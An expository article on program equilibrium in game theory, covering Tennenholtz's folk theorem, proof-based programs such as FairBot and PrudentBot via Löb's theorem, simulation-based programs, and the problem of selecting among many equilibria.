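# The multiplicity of equilibria in program equilibrium and Löbian cooperation

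## Programs that read each other and the many outcomes they can sustain

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory for settings where players submit computer programs that choose their actions for them, and each program can read the others' source code before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz named the concept in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He showed that two such programs can cooperate in a game where players who choose directly would not. He also showed that programs can sustain almost any other outcome of the game, including wasteful and very unequal ones. With so many equilibria, the theory gives little help in predicting which one two programmers will reach, or in advising them which one they should reach. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

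### The Prisoner's Dilemma with readable source code

Most work on the subject starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a simple version in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Each of two players either defects, which adds 1 to their own payoff, or cooperates, which adds 3 to the other player's payoff. Each cares only about their own total. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

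| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes some player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because mutual cooperation gives both players 3 instead of 1.

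A program game adds a stage before this game, which is then called the base game. Each player submits a program, every program receives the text of the others, and each then outputs an action in the base game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Tennenholtz wrote his programs in a small language without loops, so that every program halts, and he assigned a very bad payoff to anyone who submits a program with a syntax error. He had in mind software agents such as the proxies that bid for users on eBay. Oesterheld treats the program game as a model of AI systems whose owners disclose the code they run.

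The extra stage matters only if a program's action depends on the other program's text. The simplest such program cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, named this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies. R. Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) wrote about programs whose actions depend on each other's code before Tennenholtz did.

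If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players play only once, with no contract and no later rounds in which to retaliate.

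This cooperation depends on both players having submitted identical program text. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". An extra space or a harmless rewording, such as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", breaks the match. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee gave his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other. LaVictoire and colleagues compared a population of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques. Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result.

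Programs are brittle when a stray semicolon can make them fail even though the players agree completely about what the programs should do. Multiplicity is a different problem that is easily confused with brittleness. Players may write flawless programs and still fail because they had different outcomes in mind. A better way of recognising a cooperative opponent helps with brittleness, but it does not tell the players which outcome to aim for.

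Even the Prisoner's Dilemma has more than one program equilibrium. If both players submit a program that always defects, each gets 1, and neither can do better by switching programs. Similarly, in any base game, players can submit programs that ignore each other and play a Nash equilibrium of that game, and no player gains by switching. Letting programs read source code therefore adds equilibrium outcomes to a game without removing any.

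### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

How many it adds depends on how badly the players can hurt one another. A player's minimax payoff is the most that player can secure when all the others act to hold that player's payoff down. For player *i* with payoff function *u*ᵢ it is

*v*ᵢ = min over *s*₋ᵢ of [ max over *s*ᵢ of *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ],

where *s*₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone else, which they may randomise, and *s*ᵢ for player *i*'s own reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the worst that an opponent can do is defect, the best reply is to defect as well, and the minimax payoff is 1. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff.

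Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are both feasible, meaning that some combination of actions, randomised if necessary, produces them, and individually rational. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. The familiar folk theorems concern repeated games, in which a player who deviates in one round can expect punishment in later rounds. A program game can punish deviation in a single round because the programs read each other before either acts.

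The proof constructs a single program for all the players to submit. Its text opens with a list of constants. For every player, the list contains that player's part in the target outcome, which is the combination of actions that the program is written to join if the others do their part. It also contains, for every player *i*, the actions by which the others can hold *i* down to *v*ᵢ. The program then does the following:

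1. It looks up its own index, that is, which player it is acting for.
2. It goes through the other players in order and compares each one's program with its own text.
3. At the first mismatch, say with player *i*, it plays its share of the punishment against *i* and stops.
4. If every text matches, it plays its own part in the target outcome.

The index lets identical programs act differently, so the target outcome can assign different roles to different players. If everyone submits the program, all the comparisons succeed and the target outcome occurs. If player *i* alone submits something else, every other program finds the mismatch and punishes *i*, who then gets at most *v*ᵢ. The target outcome gives *i* at least that much, so *i* gains nothing by switching. The proof holds even though the punishment may hurt the punishers just as much, because in equilibrium nobody deviates and the programs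 never carry it out.

The theorem also includes a converse, that no program equilibrium gives a player less than the minimax payoff. With two players, this holds because a player can always switch to a program that ignores its opponent and plays the randomised action with the highest guaranteed payoff. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, that guarantee equals the minimax payoff.

Tennenholtz noted in a footnote that his programs randomise independently of each other, so the theorem does not cover payoffs that the players could reach only by tossing a shared coin. This restriction excludes no payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, because independent randomising already reaches every weighted average of the four payoff pairs. To simplify the exposition, Tennenholtz also ignored the fact that a computer can represent probabilities only to a limited precision.

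Oesterheld gave Filan an example of what the theorem permits, in which player 1 cooperates 60% of the time and player 2 always cooperates. Player 1 receives 3 from player 2 every time and gains another 1 in the 40% of cases where player 1 defects, for an average of 3.4. Player 2 receives 3 only 60% of the time, for an average of 1.8. Player 2 may well resent the arrangement, but player 1's program is certain to defect if player 2 departs from it, which would leave player 2 with at most 1. Both 3.4 and 1.8 exceed 1, so the arrangement is stable.

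The 60% has no special status. If player 1 cooperates with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*, their payoffs are 3*q* + (1 − *p*) and 3*p* + (1 − *q*). Both are at least 1 whenever 3*q* ≥ *p* and 3*p* ≥ *q*. Against a player who always cooperates, the other can cooperate with a probability as low as one third, which gives the exploiter about 3.67 and the cooperator exactly 1. Oesterheld pointed out that complete exploitation is impossible, because a player who gets 0 would rather defect. But in the square of all combinations of *p* and *q*, two thirds of the area satisfies both inequalities, and an equilibrium exists for every point in that region.

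### Dividing ten

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Players' interests conflict more directly in a bargaining game. Two players divide ten units of money, and each names an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Without programs or randomising, this game has twelve equilibria. Eleven are the efficient splits, from 10 and 0 to 0 and 10. A player who asks for more pushes the total above 10 and gets nothing, while a player who asks for less gets less. The twelfth is breakdown, where both players demand 10. Each gets nothing and cannot do better, since the opponent's demand leaves nothing to claim. Each equilibrium gives a different payoff pair. Any pair of demands that adds up to less than 10 is unstable, because either player could gain by asking for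 a little more.

Programs remove that instability. A player's minimax payoff is 0 in this game, because the opponent can always demand 10, so every outcome is individually rational. Take any pair of whole numbers *a* and *b* that adds up to 10 or less, and let both players submit the program "if the texts match, player 1 names *a* and player 2 names *b*; otherwise name 10". A player who submits anything else gets nothing, so the pair is an equilibrium outcome. There are 11 + 10 + … + 1 = 66 such pairs. In one of them, each player gets 1 and eight units go unclaimed, because either player would get nothing by switching to a program that demands more.

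The threat to demand 10 is essential here. A more accommodating program might name 5 against its own copy but take the most it can get against an opponent with a fixed demand, so that it names 1 against "always name 9". The even split between two such programs is not an equilibrium, because either player would do better to submit "always name 9". An equilibrium at 5 and 5 requires programs that leave both players with nothing rather than accept 1, and the same kind of threat can enforce 9 and 1 equally well.

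### Fairness and enforcement

Vladimir Slepnev, writing on the forum LessWrong as cousin_it, raised the resulting objection in 2010, in the comments on his post *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. Another participant had suggested a program that plays its minimax action unless it can prove that its other action would give it a higher payoff. Slepnev replied that with more than two actions, somebody would first have to specify which outcome was fair. Replacing the comparison of texts with proofs based on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, would only change the method of enforcement. "Fairness and enforcement are orthogonal issues," he wrote, and he thought people kept hoping that better enforcement would also give them fairness.

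Oesterheld, who works in the field, takes a similar view. He told Filan in February 2026 that game theorists often regard folk theorems as positive results, but that he has "very mixed feelings" about them because they amount to saying that "anything can happen". A player's minimax payoff is the most they can get when everyone else is trying to hold their payoff down. In many games that is very little, so an outcome can give every player at least their minimax payoff and still be dreadful. Economists have met the same problem in bargaining over time. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, observe that when players can offer each other enforceable contracts, theory is "silent" on how they will split the surplus, again because a folk theorem applies.

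Two complaints are combined here. The first is that some equilibria are wasteful or lopsided, and players could coordinate perfectly and still end up in one of them, with 1 unit each out of ten or with 1.8 against 3.4. The second is that players who aim at different equilibria may reach none of them, even if every equilibrium is good. Filan raised this second point in reply to Oesterheld, arguing that the more equilibria there are, the less likely players are to settle on the same one.

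In the game of dividing ten, suppose that player 1 writes a program for the split 4 and 6, and player 2 writes one for 5 and 5. If they had named their numbers directly, 4 and 5, each would have received what they asked for, with one unit left over. Because the program texts differ, however, both programs demand 10, and both players get nothing. If each player picked one of the eleven efficient splits at random, their direct demands would be compatible with probability 6/11, but their programs would match with probability only 1/11. Real players do not pick at random, so these figures are only an illustration. Still, any program that punishes every mismatch will cause some breakdowns even when the players' direct demands are compatible.

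Discarding the bad equilibria would not solve this problem. Without the 55 pairs that leave money unclaimed, the eleven efficient splits would remain, and the players' interests conflict most directly over those. Oesterheld pointed out that when the programs share a source of randomness, the equilibrium payoffs form a connected region, and players may find it easier to meet somewhere in such a region than to choose the same one of six isolated points. How much that helps depends on how the programs respond to a near miss, and programs that compare texts treat a near miss like any other deviation.

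The folk theorem can also be read more optimistically. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in their own *Program Equilibrium*, find the Prisoner's Dilemma frustrating because each prisoner wants to say "I'll cooperate if he will" but has no way to say it. Tennenholtz's construction provides a way, and they rank it among the most compelling applications of computer science to game theory. On this reading, the important fact is that an efficient equilibrium exists at all, since the base game has none for players to select. The large number of equilibria then gives players flexibility, because they can write code that enforces whatever reasonable outcome they agree on. Oesterheld notes that if they can talk beforehand, one can propose a program and the other can submit the same text.

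Slepnev's remark is compatible with all of this. He did not doubt that programs can enforce agreements, but he doubted that enforcement would settle which agreement to make. The benefit of using programs also depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, access to source code makes an efficient outcome stable, which no efficient outcome was in the original game. In dividing ten, all eleven efficient splits were already equilibria without programs. Programs add 54 payoff pairs to the original twelve, and each of the added pairs leaves part of the ten unclaimed.

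## What Löb's theorem settles and what it leaves open

Löb's theorem (1955) implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each FairBot searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. Without the theorem, mutual defection would look as consistent as mutual cooperation, since both searches might fail. The theorem therefore removes one source of multiplicity, which is doubt about what two given programs will do to each other. It does not determine which programs the players choose, and it supports almost any outcome of that choice equally well.

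### How two FairBots find a proof

The theorem concerns formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode proofs as numbers, so some sentences of arithmetic describe proofs in PA itself. Let □φ be the sentence that a proof of φ exists, and let PA ⊢ φ mean that PA proves φ. The theorem then states:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ, meaning that φ is true provided that φ has a proof in PA, then PA proves φ. PA therefore proves □φ → φ only for the sentences it proves anyway, although someone who trusts PA might expect it to do so for every sentence. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that the best-known case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency only if it also proves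 a contradiction.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". Suppose that ψ has a proof. Then PA proves "if ψ has a proof, then φ". It also proves that ψ has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that PA can represent. So PA proves φ, and by the premise of the theorem φ is true. This shows that if ψ has a proof, then φ is true, which is equivalent to ψ. All of this reasoning can take place inside PA, so ψ does have a proof, and φ follows. The argument uses the self-reference only once and avoids the endless regress of "I prove that you prove that I prove" that two FairBots seem to face.

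Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, applied the theorem to two FairBots with different code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of these lines, in which ∧ means "and":

1. □A → B and □B → A, because each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
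2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of two statements together yields a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

The proofs that the two programs search for therefore exist, so both programs find them and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who also remarked that fairness and enforcement are orthogonal. The pair is also an equilibrium, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as PA proves only true statements. A player who replaces their own FairBot therefore cannot get the payoff of 4 and does no better than the 3 they already have.

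The five lines don't require the programs' texts to match, so two FairBots cooperate even if their authors used different programming languages or different ways of encoding proofs as numbers. The authors can even choose different formal systems, provided both systems prove everything in some common system strong enough for the argument. CliqueBot defects in all these cases because the programs' texts differ.

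Barasz and colleagues also proved that there is exactly one outcome when any two programs of a type they call modal agents play each other. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's behaviour towards it and towards simpler modal agents. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge had earlier looked for combinations of actions that fit both programs' rules, an approach that often yields several answers or none.

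FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could defect at no risk and get 4. PrudentBot corrects this with a second test. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its proof search fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails without assuming its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with its copies and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and never cooperates with a defector.

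### Searches of finite length

These programs search through infinitely many possible proofs, which no computer can do. Barasz and colleagues expected their results to carry over to finite searches. Critch (2016) proved the finite version of their main result in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let □ₖ stand for provability in at most *k* characters, and let *p*(*k*) be the sentence "FairBot with search limit *k* cooperates with its copy". FairBot's code guarantees □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*. Critch's version of Löb's theorem implies that if the proof system can prove this for all *k*, then *p*(*k*) is true for every *k* above some threshold.

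Suppose one FairBot searches for proofs of its opponent's cooperation up to *m* characters long, and another searches up to *n*. They will cooperate whenever *m* and *n* are both large enough, even if the two limits differ. Critch adds to each program's limit an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Otherwise a program with a short limit might not have room even to write down its opponent's much larger limit. The theorem covers any two programs that cooperate on finding such a proof, whatever else their code contains.

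No one knows how large the limits must be, and Levine lists this as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) proves that two FairBots cooperate in a fully specified proof system, and the proof assistant Lean checked every step, but this theorem, too, establishes only that a threshold exists. The paper also finds that a finite PrudentBot exists, but whether it cooperates with its own copy or with FairBot depends on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that a search of a given length finds nothing.

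### The same argument for defection

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call FairBot DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and study it alongside its mirror image CUPOD, "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". CUPOD seems kinder because it cooperates by default and never exploits a cooperator, since it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect.

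Two CUPODs nevertheless defect against each other. Let *q*(*k*) be the sentence "CUPOD with search limit *k* defects against its copy". CUPOD's code guarantees □ₖ*q*(*k*) → *q*(*k*), so for large *k*, *q*(*k*) follows by the bounded version of Löb's theorem. The derivation is the same as FairBot's, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", and it doesn't use the payoffs. In both cases, the two copies take the action their code prescribes if it finds a proof. They would take the other action only if the search failed.

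Löb's theorem does not decide what happens when FairBot plays CUPOD, because neither program's action is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, but they could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it by symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code produces CUPOD. In their proof system the symbols for the two actions are interchangeable, so swapping them turns any proof into another valid proof of equal length. Swapping the words in both programs must therefore reverse both programs' actions. The swap also turns FairBot against CUPOD into CUPOD against FairBot, which is the same match with the players listed in the opposite order. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and gets 4 while CUPOD cooperates and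 gets 0.

This outcome holds at every search limit if both programs have the same limit and the proof system has the required symmetry. Two CUPODs are therefore not in equilibrium, since either player could switch to FairBot and get 4 instead of 1, so CUPOD adds no bad equilibrium to the Prisoner's Dilemma. CUPOD matters because it shows that the logic behind FairBot's cooperation works just as well for an outcome that both players dislike.

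### Any shared target will do

FairBot generalises to any base game. Given a target outcome, each player submits the program "play my part of the target if it is provable that you play yours; otherwise punish you". Let A be the statement that program 1 plays its part, and B the statement that program 2 plays its part. The five lines above still hold, so both programs play the target. As in Tennenholtz's construction, the threat of punishment deters each player from switching programs, so the pair is an equilibrium whenever the target is individually rational.

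In the game of dividing ten, for example, suppose that each program claims 1 if it can prove that the other claims 1, and otherwise claims 10. Löb's theorem guarantees that both claim 1, leaving eight units unclaimed. A pair of programs written to divide the ten into 9 and 1 would succeed equally well in reaching that division. Critch and colleagues prove a similar result for programs that cooperate with some probability, and the same reasoning can support the arrangement in the Prisoner's Dilemma where one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates.

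Löb's theorem can secure an agreement only if both programs aim for the same outcome. Suppose that two players are dividing ten, each wants 7, and each submits the program "claim 7 if it is provable that the other claims 3; otherwise claim 10". Each program can claim only 7 or 10, so a sound proof system cannot prove that either claims 3. Both proof searches therefore fail, both programs claim 10, and both players get nothing.

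The two programs fail because "I get 7 and you get 3" describes a different split depending on which program "I" refers to. Making their texts match would not help, since they may already be identical. A longer search would not help either, because no proof of any length exists. Relaxing the test from "claims 3" to "claims at most 3" also makes no difference here, though a similar relaxation can help players whose demands are compatible, such as 4 and 5.

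LaVictoire and colleagues present FairBot as a way to cooperate without the prior coordination that CliqueBot requires. Players using FairBot don't need to agree on the wording of their programs, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma two strangers might well both think of mutual cooperation as the target. Where several targets are plausible, players still need to coordinate on one of them. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged this in their list of open problems, writing that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem but "do not provide insight on how to resolve those sorts of conflicts".

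### Efficient equilibria in other games

Alex Mennen's *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* is the most general attempt to take proof-based programs beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mennen first showed that some games have no equilibrium if the programs cannot randomise. One is matching pennies, in which two players each choose one of two sides, and player 1 wins if the sides match while player 2 wins if they differ. For any finite set of modal agents, the opponent can write a modal agent that beats them all. Even if a player chooses a program at random, some finite set will contain nearly all of the probability, so the opponent can win with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The players cannot both win nearly always, so no equilibrium exists.

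If the programs themselves can randomise, every finite game has an equilibrium. Mennen proved that at least one equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other choice of programs would make one player better off without making another worse off, though randomising over which programs to submit might. The proof starts from any equilibrium. If it is inefficient, there is an efficient outcome that leaves nobody worse off. Each player then submits a program that plays its part of the new outcome if it is provable that all the others play theirs, and otherwise behaves as in the old equilibrium. By Löb's theorem, the programs reach the new outcome. If one player deviates alone, the others behave as in the old equilibrium, where deviating was already unprofitable.

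The players can always replace a wasteful equilibrium with an efficient one, but the proof does not determine which one. Suppose two players dividing ten units fail to agree, and both get nothing. All eleven efficient splits leave neither player worse off than that, and the construction works for each of them. The players must still pick the same split before they write their programs.

Even full efficiency can be hard to reach. Mennen considered a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gains so much that both players would rather toss a coin to decide who exploits whom than cooperate. Players who choose their programs independently can still produce such a lottery, because one player can choose a program at random and the other player's program can read it and use it as the coin toss. An efficient equilibrium of this kind exists, but only if the players draw from programs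 of unlimited complexity. Mennen left open whether every game has a fully efficient equilibrium.

A game with three pirates shows that requiring efficiency may do little to narrow down the equilibria. Each pirate proposes a division of ten gold coins. If at least two proposals agree, that division takes effect, and otherwise the coins go overboard. If all three propose the same division, no pirate can change the result alone, so every division is an equilibrium even without programs. All 66 ways to divide the ten whole coins are efficient, so requiring efficiency rules none of them out. Mennen asked for an equilibrium from which no group of players could profitably deviate together. None exists, with or without programs, because two pirates can always agree to take the third one's share and split it. From 4, 3 and 3, for instance, the second and third pirates can move to 5 each.

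### Can players discard the programs that defect?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least, one might expect rational players to discard DefectBot, because a FairBot is just as safe and sometimes earns more. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. The table shows each row program's payoff against each column program, with unlimited proof searches.

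| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

FairBot does not weakly dominate DefectBot, because it earns only 3 against CooperateBot, while DefectBot earns 4. PrudentBot also earns 4 against CooperateBot. If these four were the only programs available, PrudentBot would weakly dominate DefectBot, and the argument for discarding DefectBot would succeed.

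But players can write other programs, including one that cooperates with DefectBot's exact text and defects against everything else. DefectBot earns 4 against this program and any other program earns at most 1, so no program weakly dominates DefectBot once this opponent is possible. The problem remains if players are limited to modal agents, which cannot compare texts. Barasz and colleagues showed that whenever two modal agents behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

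They replied that such perverse opponents should not be expected in practice, and that PrudentBot does well enough against the programs likely to arise. That is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about which programs people will write, and they had no formal way to state that judgement. It would also help little in dividing ten. Against a program that claims 7 if the other provably claims 3, a program that accepts 3 earns 3 and one written for an even split earns nothing. Against a program written for an even split, the program that accepts 3 earns nothing and another even-split program earns 5. Neither reply dominates the other, even though none of these programs is perverse.

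### Predicting outcomes before assuming equilibrium

Critch and colleagues question whether analysis should start from equilibrium. They argue that if designers cannot foresee how their programs will play even a single game, "it would make little sense to model those designers as being in equilibrium". They recommend first working out how given programs play against each other.

There is strong evidence that people predict these outcomes badly. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty how two FairBots would play, around 95% wrongly expected the searches to run out and both programs to defect. Specialists make such mistakes too. Critch and colleagues themselves described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection, and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues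 proved that it defects against everyone if its search limit is large enough. In formal logic, "if I cooperate, you defect" is automatically true when I do not cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore satisfy its test and make it defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that it does defect. Its cooperative counterpart, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, and so do a CIMCIC and a FairBot.

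Better predictions would let designers avoid mistakes like these, and without such predictions, a claim that two designers are in equilibrium means little. But knowing every outcome does not reduce the number of equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues worked out how eight programs play against one another, relying on an assumption about proof lengths for two of the pairings, and still found equilibria of full cooperation and of full defection. When two designers divide ten and both want 7, they can see from the programs' possible outputs that both will get nothing. Either could prevent this by writing the program that claims 3, but each would prefer that the other do it.

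## Whether limits on what programs do or see reduce the number of equilibria

Tennenholtz's folk theorem relies on programs that can react to any detail of each other's text. If programs had less freedom, they might sustain fewer equilibria, and perhaps mainly good ones. Some researchers therefore study programs that use their opponent's code only by running it. Others study programs that receive only a measure of how similar their opponent is to themselves.

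### Simulating the opponent

The simplest program of the first type runs its opponent against itself and copies the action its opponent takes. This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But two copies of it never produce an action, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on.

Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot avoids this loop by cooperating outright with a small probability ε instead of simulating its opponent. When two such programs meet, each nested simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1, after (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average (99 if ε is 0.01). The innermost program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that action, and so on back to the top. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore always cooperate, however small ε is.

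Against a program that always defects, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the defector gets 1 + 3ε on average and a cooperator gets 3, so defecting gains nothing as long as ε is at most 2/3. Defecting only some of the time does not help either, because a program that cooperates with probability *p* gets 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*, which rises with *p* whenever ε is below 2/3. A small ε also limits the loss to the player who submitted the ε-grounded FairBot, who gets 1 − ε against a defector instead of the 1 that FairBot would secure.

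Oesterheld compared the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The general form of the program plays some opening action with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and applies a fixed rule to the simulated action. A single match between two such programs corresponds to a repeated game where each player sees only the opponent's last move and the game ends with probability ε after each round. A program inherits properties of the matching strategy, such as how much an opponent can exploit it. But some strategies, such as grim trigger (which defects forever after a single defection), have no matching program because they need a longer memory.

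### Different programs with the same target

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these programs are a good answer to the complaint that there are too many equilibria, because players do not have to agree on which one to use. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proved that, under mild conditions and with unlimited proof searches, any two of the following four programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium: the ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based programs FairBot, PrudentBot and CIMCIC.

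Löb's theorem shows that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If the ε-grounded FairBot provably cooperates, FairBot cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. So it is provable that if the ε-grounded FairBot provably cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it therefore provably cooperates, and so FairBot cooperates as well. CIMCIC does not need Löb's theorem against the ε-grounded FairBot, because it looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, and this follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's code.

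The original PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot therefore relaxes this condition to provable defection with probability at least θ. The full result holds when 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε. If θ is greater than 1 − ε, PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded FairBot. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four.

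Two strangers who have read different papers and use different methods can thus each get a payoff of 3 without communicating. Counting pairs of programs would greatly overstate how hard it is for them to coordinate, since many pairs lead to the same outcome. However, the four programs are compatible because they all have mutual cooperation as their target outcome.

Suppose instead that player 1 hopes to cooperate only 60% of the time while player 2 always cooperates. Player 1's program cooperates with probability 0.6 if it runs no simulation or if the simulated player 2 cooperates, and it defects if the simulated player 2 defects. If player 2 uses an ε-grounded FairBot, the chance of cooperation falls by 40% each time the chain of simulations passes through player 1's program. With ε at 0.01, player 1 cooperates about 3% of the time and player 2 about 4%. Both players get only slightly more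 than 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

The game of dividing ten has no obvious common target. A simulating program can claim its own share of a target split and switch to claiming 10 if the simulated opponent departs from that split. Like the proof-based programs, two such programs can reach any split that both players aim for, but both players get nothing if each wants 7.

Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a program could respond more gently to an opponent who cooperates in a somewhat self-serving way. It could stay fairly cooperative and punish just enough that the opponent doesn't gain from the bias. This would make disagreements less harmful, but the programmer would still have to decide which splits count as biased.

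### Simulation with shared random numbers

With three players, Oesterheld's construction may never halt if every program simulates both of the others, because the simulations multiply faster than the ε chance of stopping can end them. With ε at 0.1, the process ends with probability at most 1/9.

Cooper and colleagues solved this problem by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. Each program gets a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it plays its opening action. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs then have lower counts, and they all stop at the same point in the list. By removing one number, then two, and so on, a program can reconstruct a history of simulated rounds. It can therefore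 use grim trigger or any other computable strategy for a repeated game.

If all the programs read the same public list, the folk theorem holds again. Every feasible payoff combination that gives each player strictly more than their minimax payoff can be reached in equilibrium. This includes payoffs that players can reach only by tossing a shared coin, which Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover. So limiting programs to simulation does not by itself reduce the number of equilibria.

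Sharing a list of random numbers also gives the players more to coordinate on. For their play to match a repeated game exactly, all programs must use the same list and the same ε, and must punish anyone who uses private random numbers. Filan objected that the world has many public sources of randomness and that it is not obvious which one players would use. Programs with slightly different values of ε still halt, as Oesterheld pointed out, but their play no longer corresponds to a repeated game.

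### Defections that the others detect separately

Some equilibria disappear if each program has only its own private random numbers. Oesterheld explained why to Filan using the example of a third player, Alice, who defects at random. The other two programs each simulate Alice with their own random numbers, which differ from hers. One simulation may show her defecting while the other shows her cooperating, and neither shows what she will do in the real game. If a punishment works only when both of the others carry it out, Alice will often escape it.

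In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14, though at most two can do this, and the remaining pirates get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two or more pirates hire lawyers, everybody gets 9, but a pirate who is the only one to hire a lawyer cannot stop a defector.

Suppose that pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, depending on a random number that stays the same throughout any one program's simulations. The other pirates then learn no more from a long simulated history than from a single round. Each detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, so both detect it and hire lawyers with probability at most 9/16. Pirate 1 gets at least 10.75 on average, which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets at least 10.66.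 Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues proved that the same holds for all programs that use the others' code only by running it, as long as no program can punish a deviation by refusing to halt.

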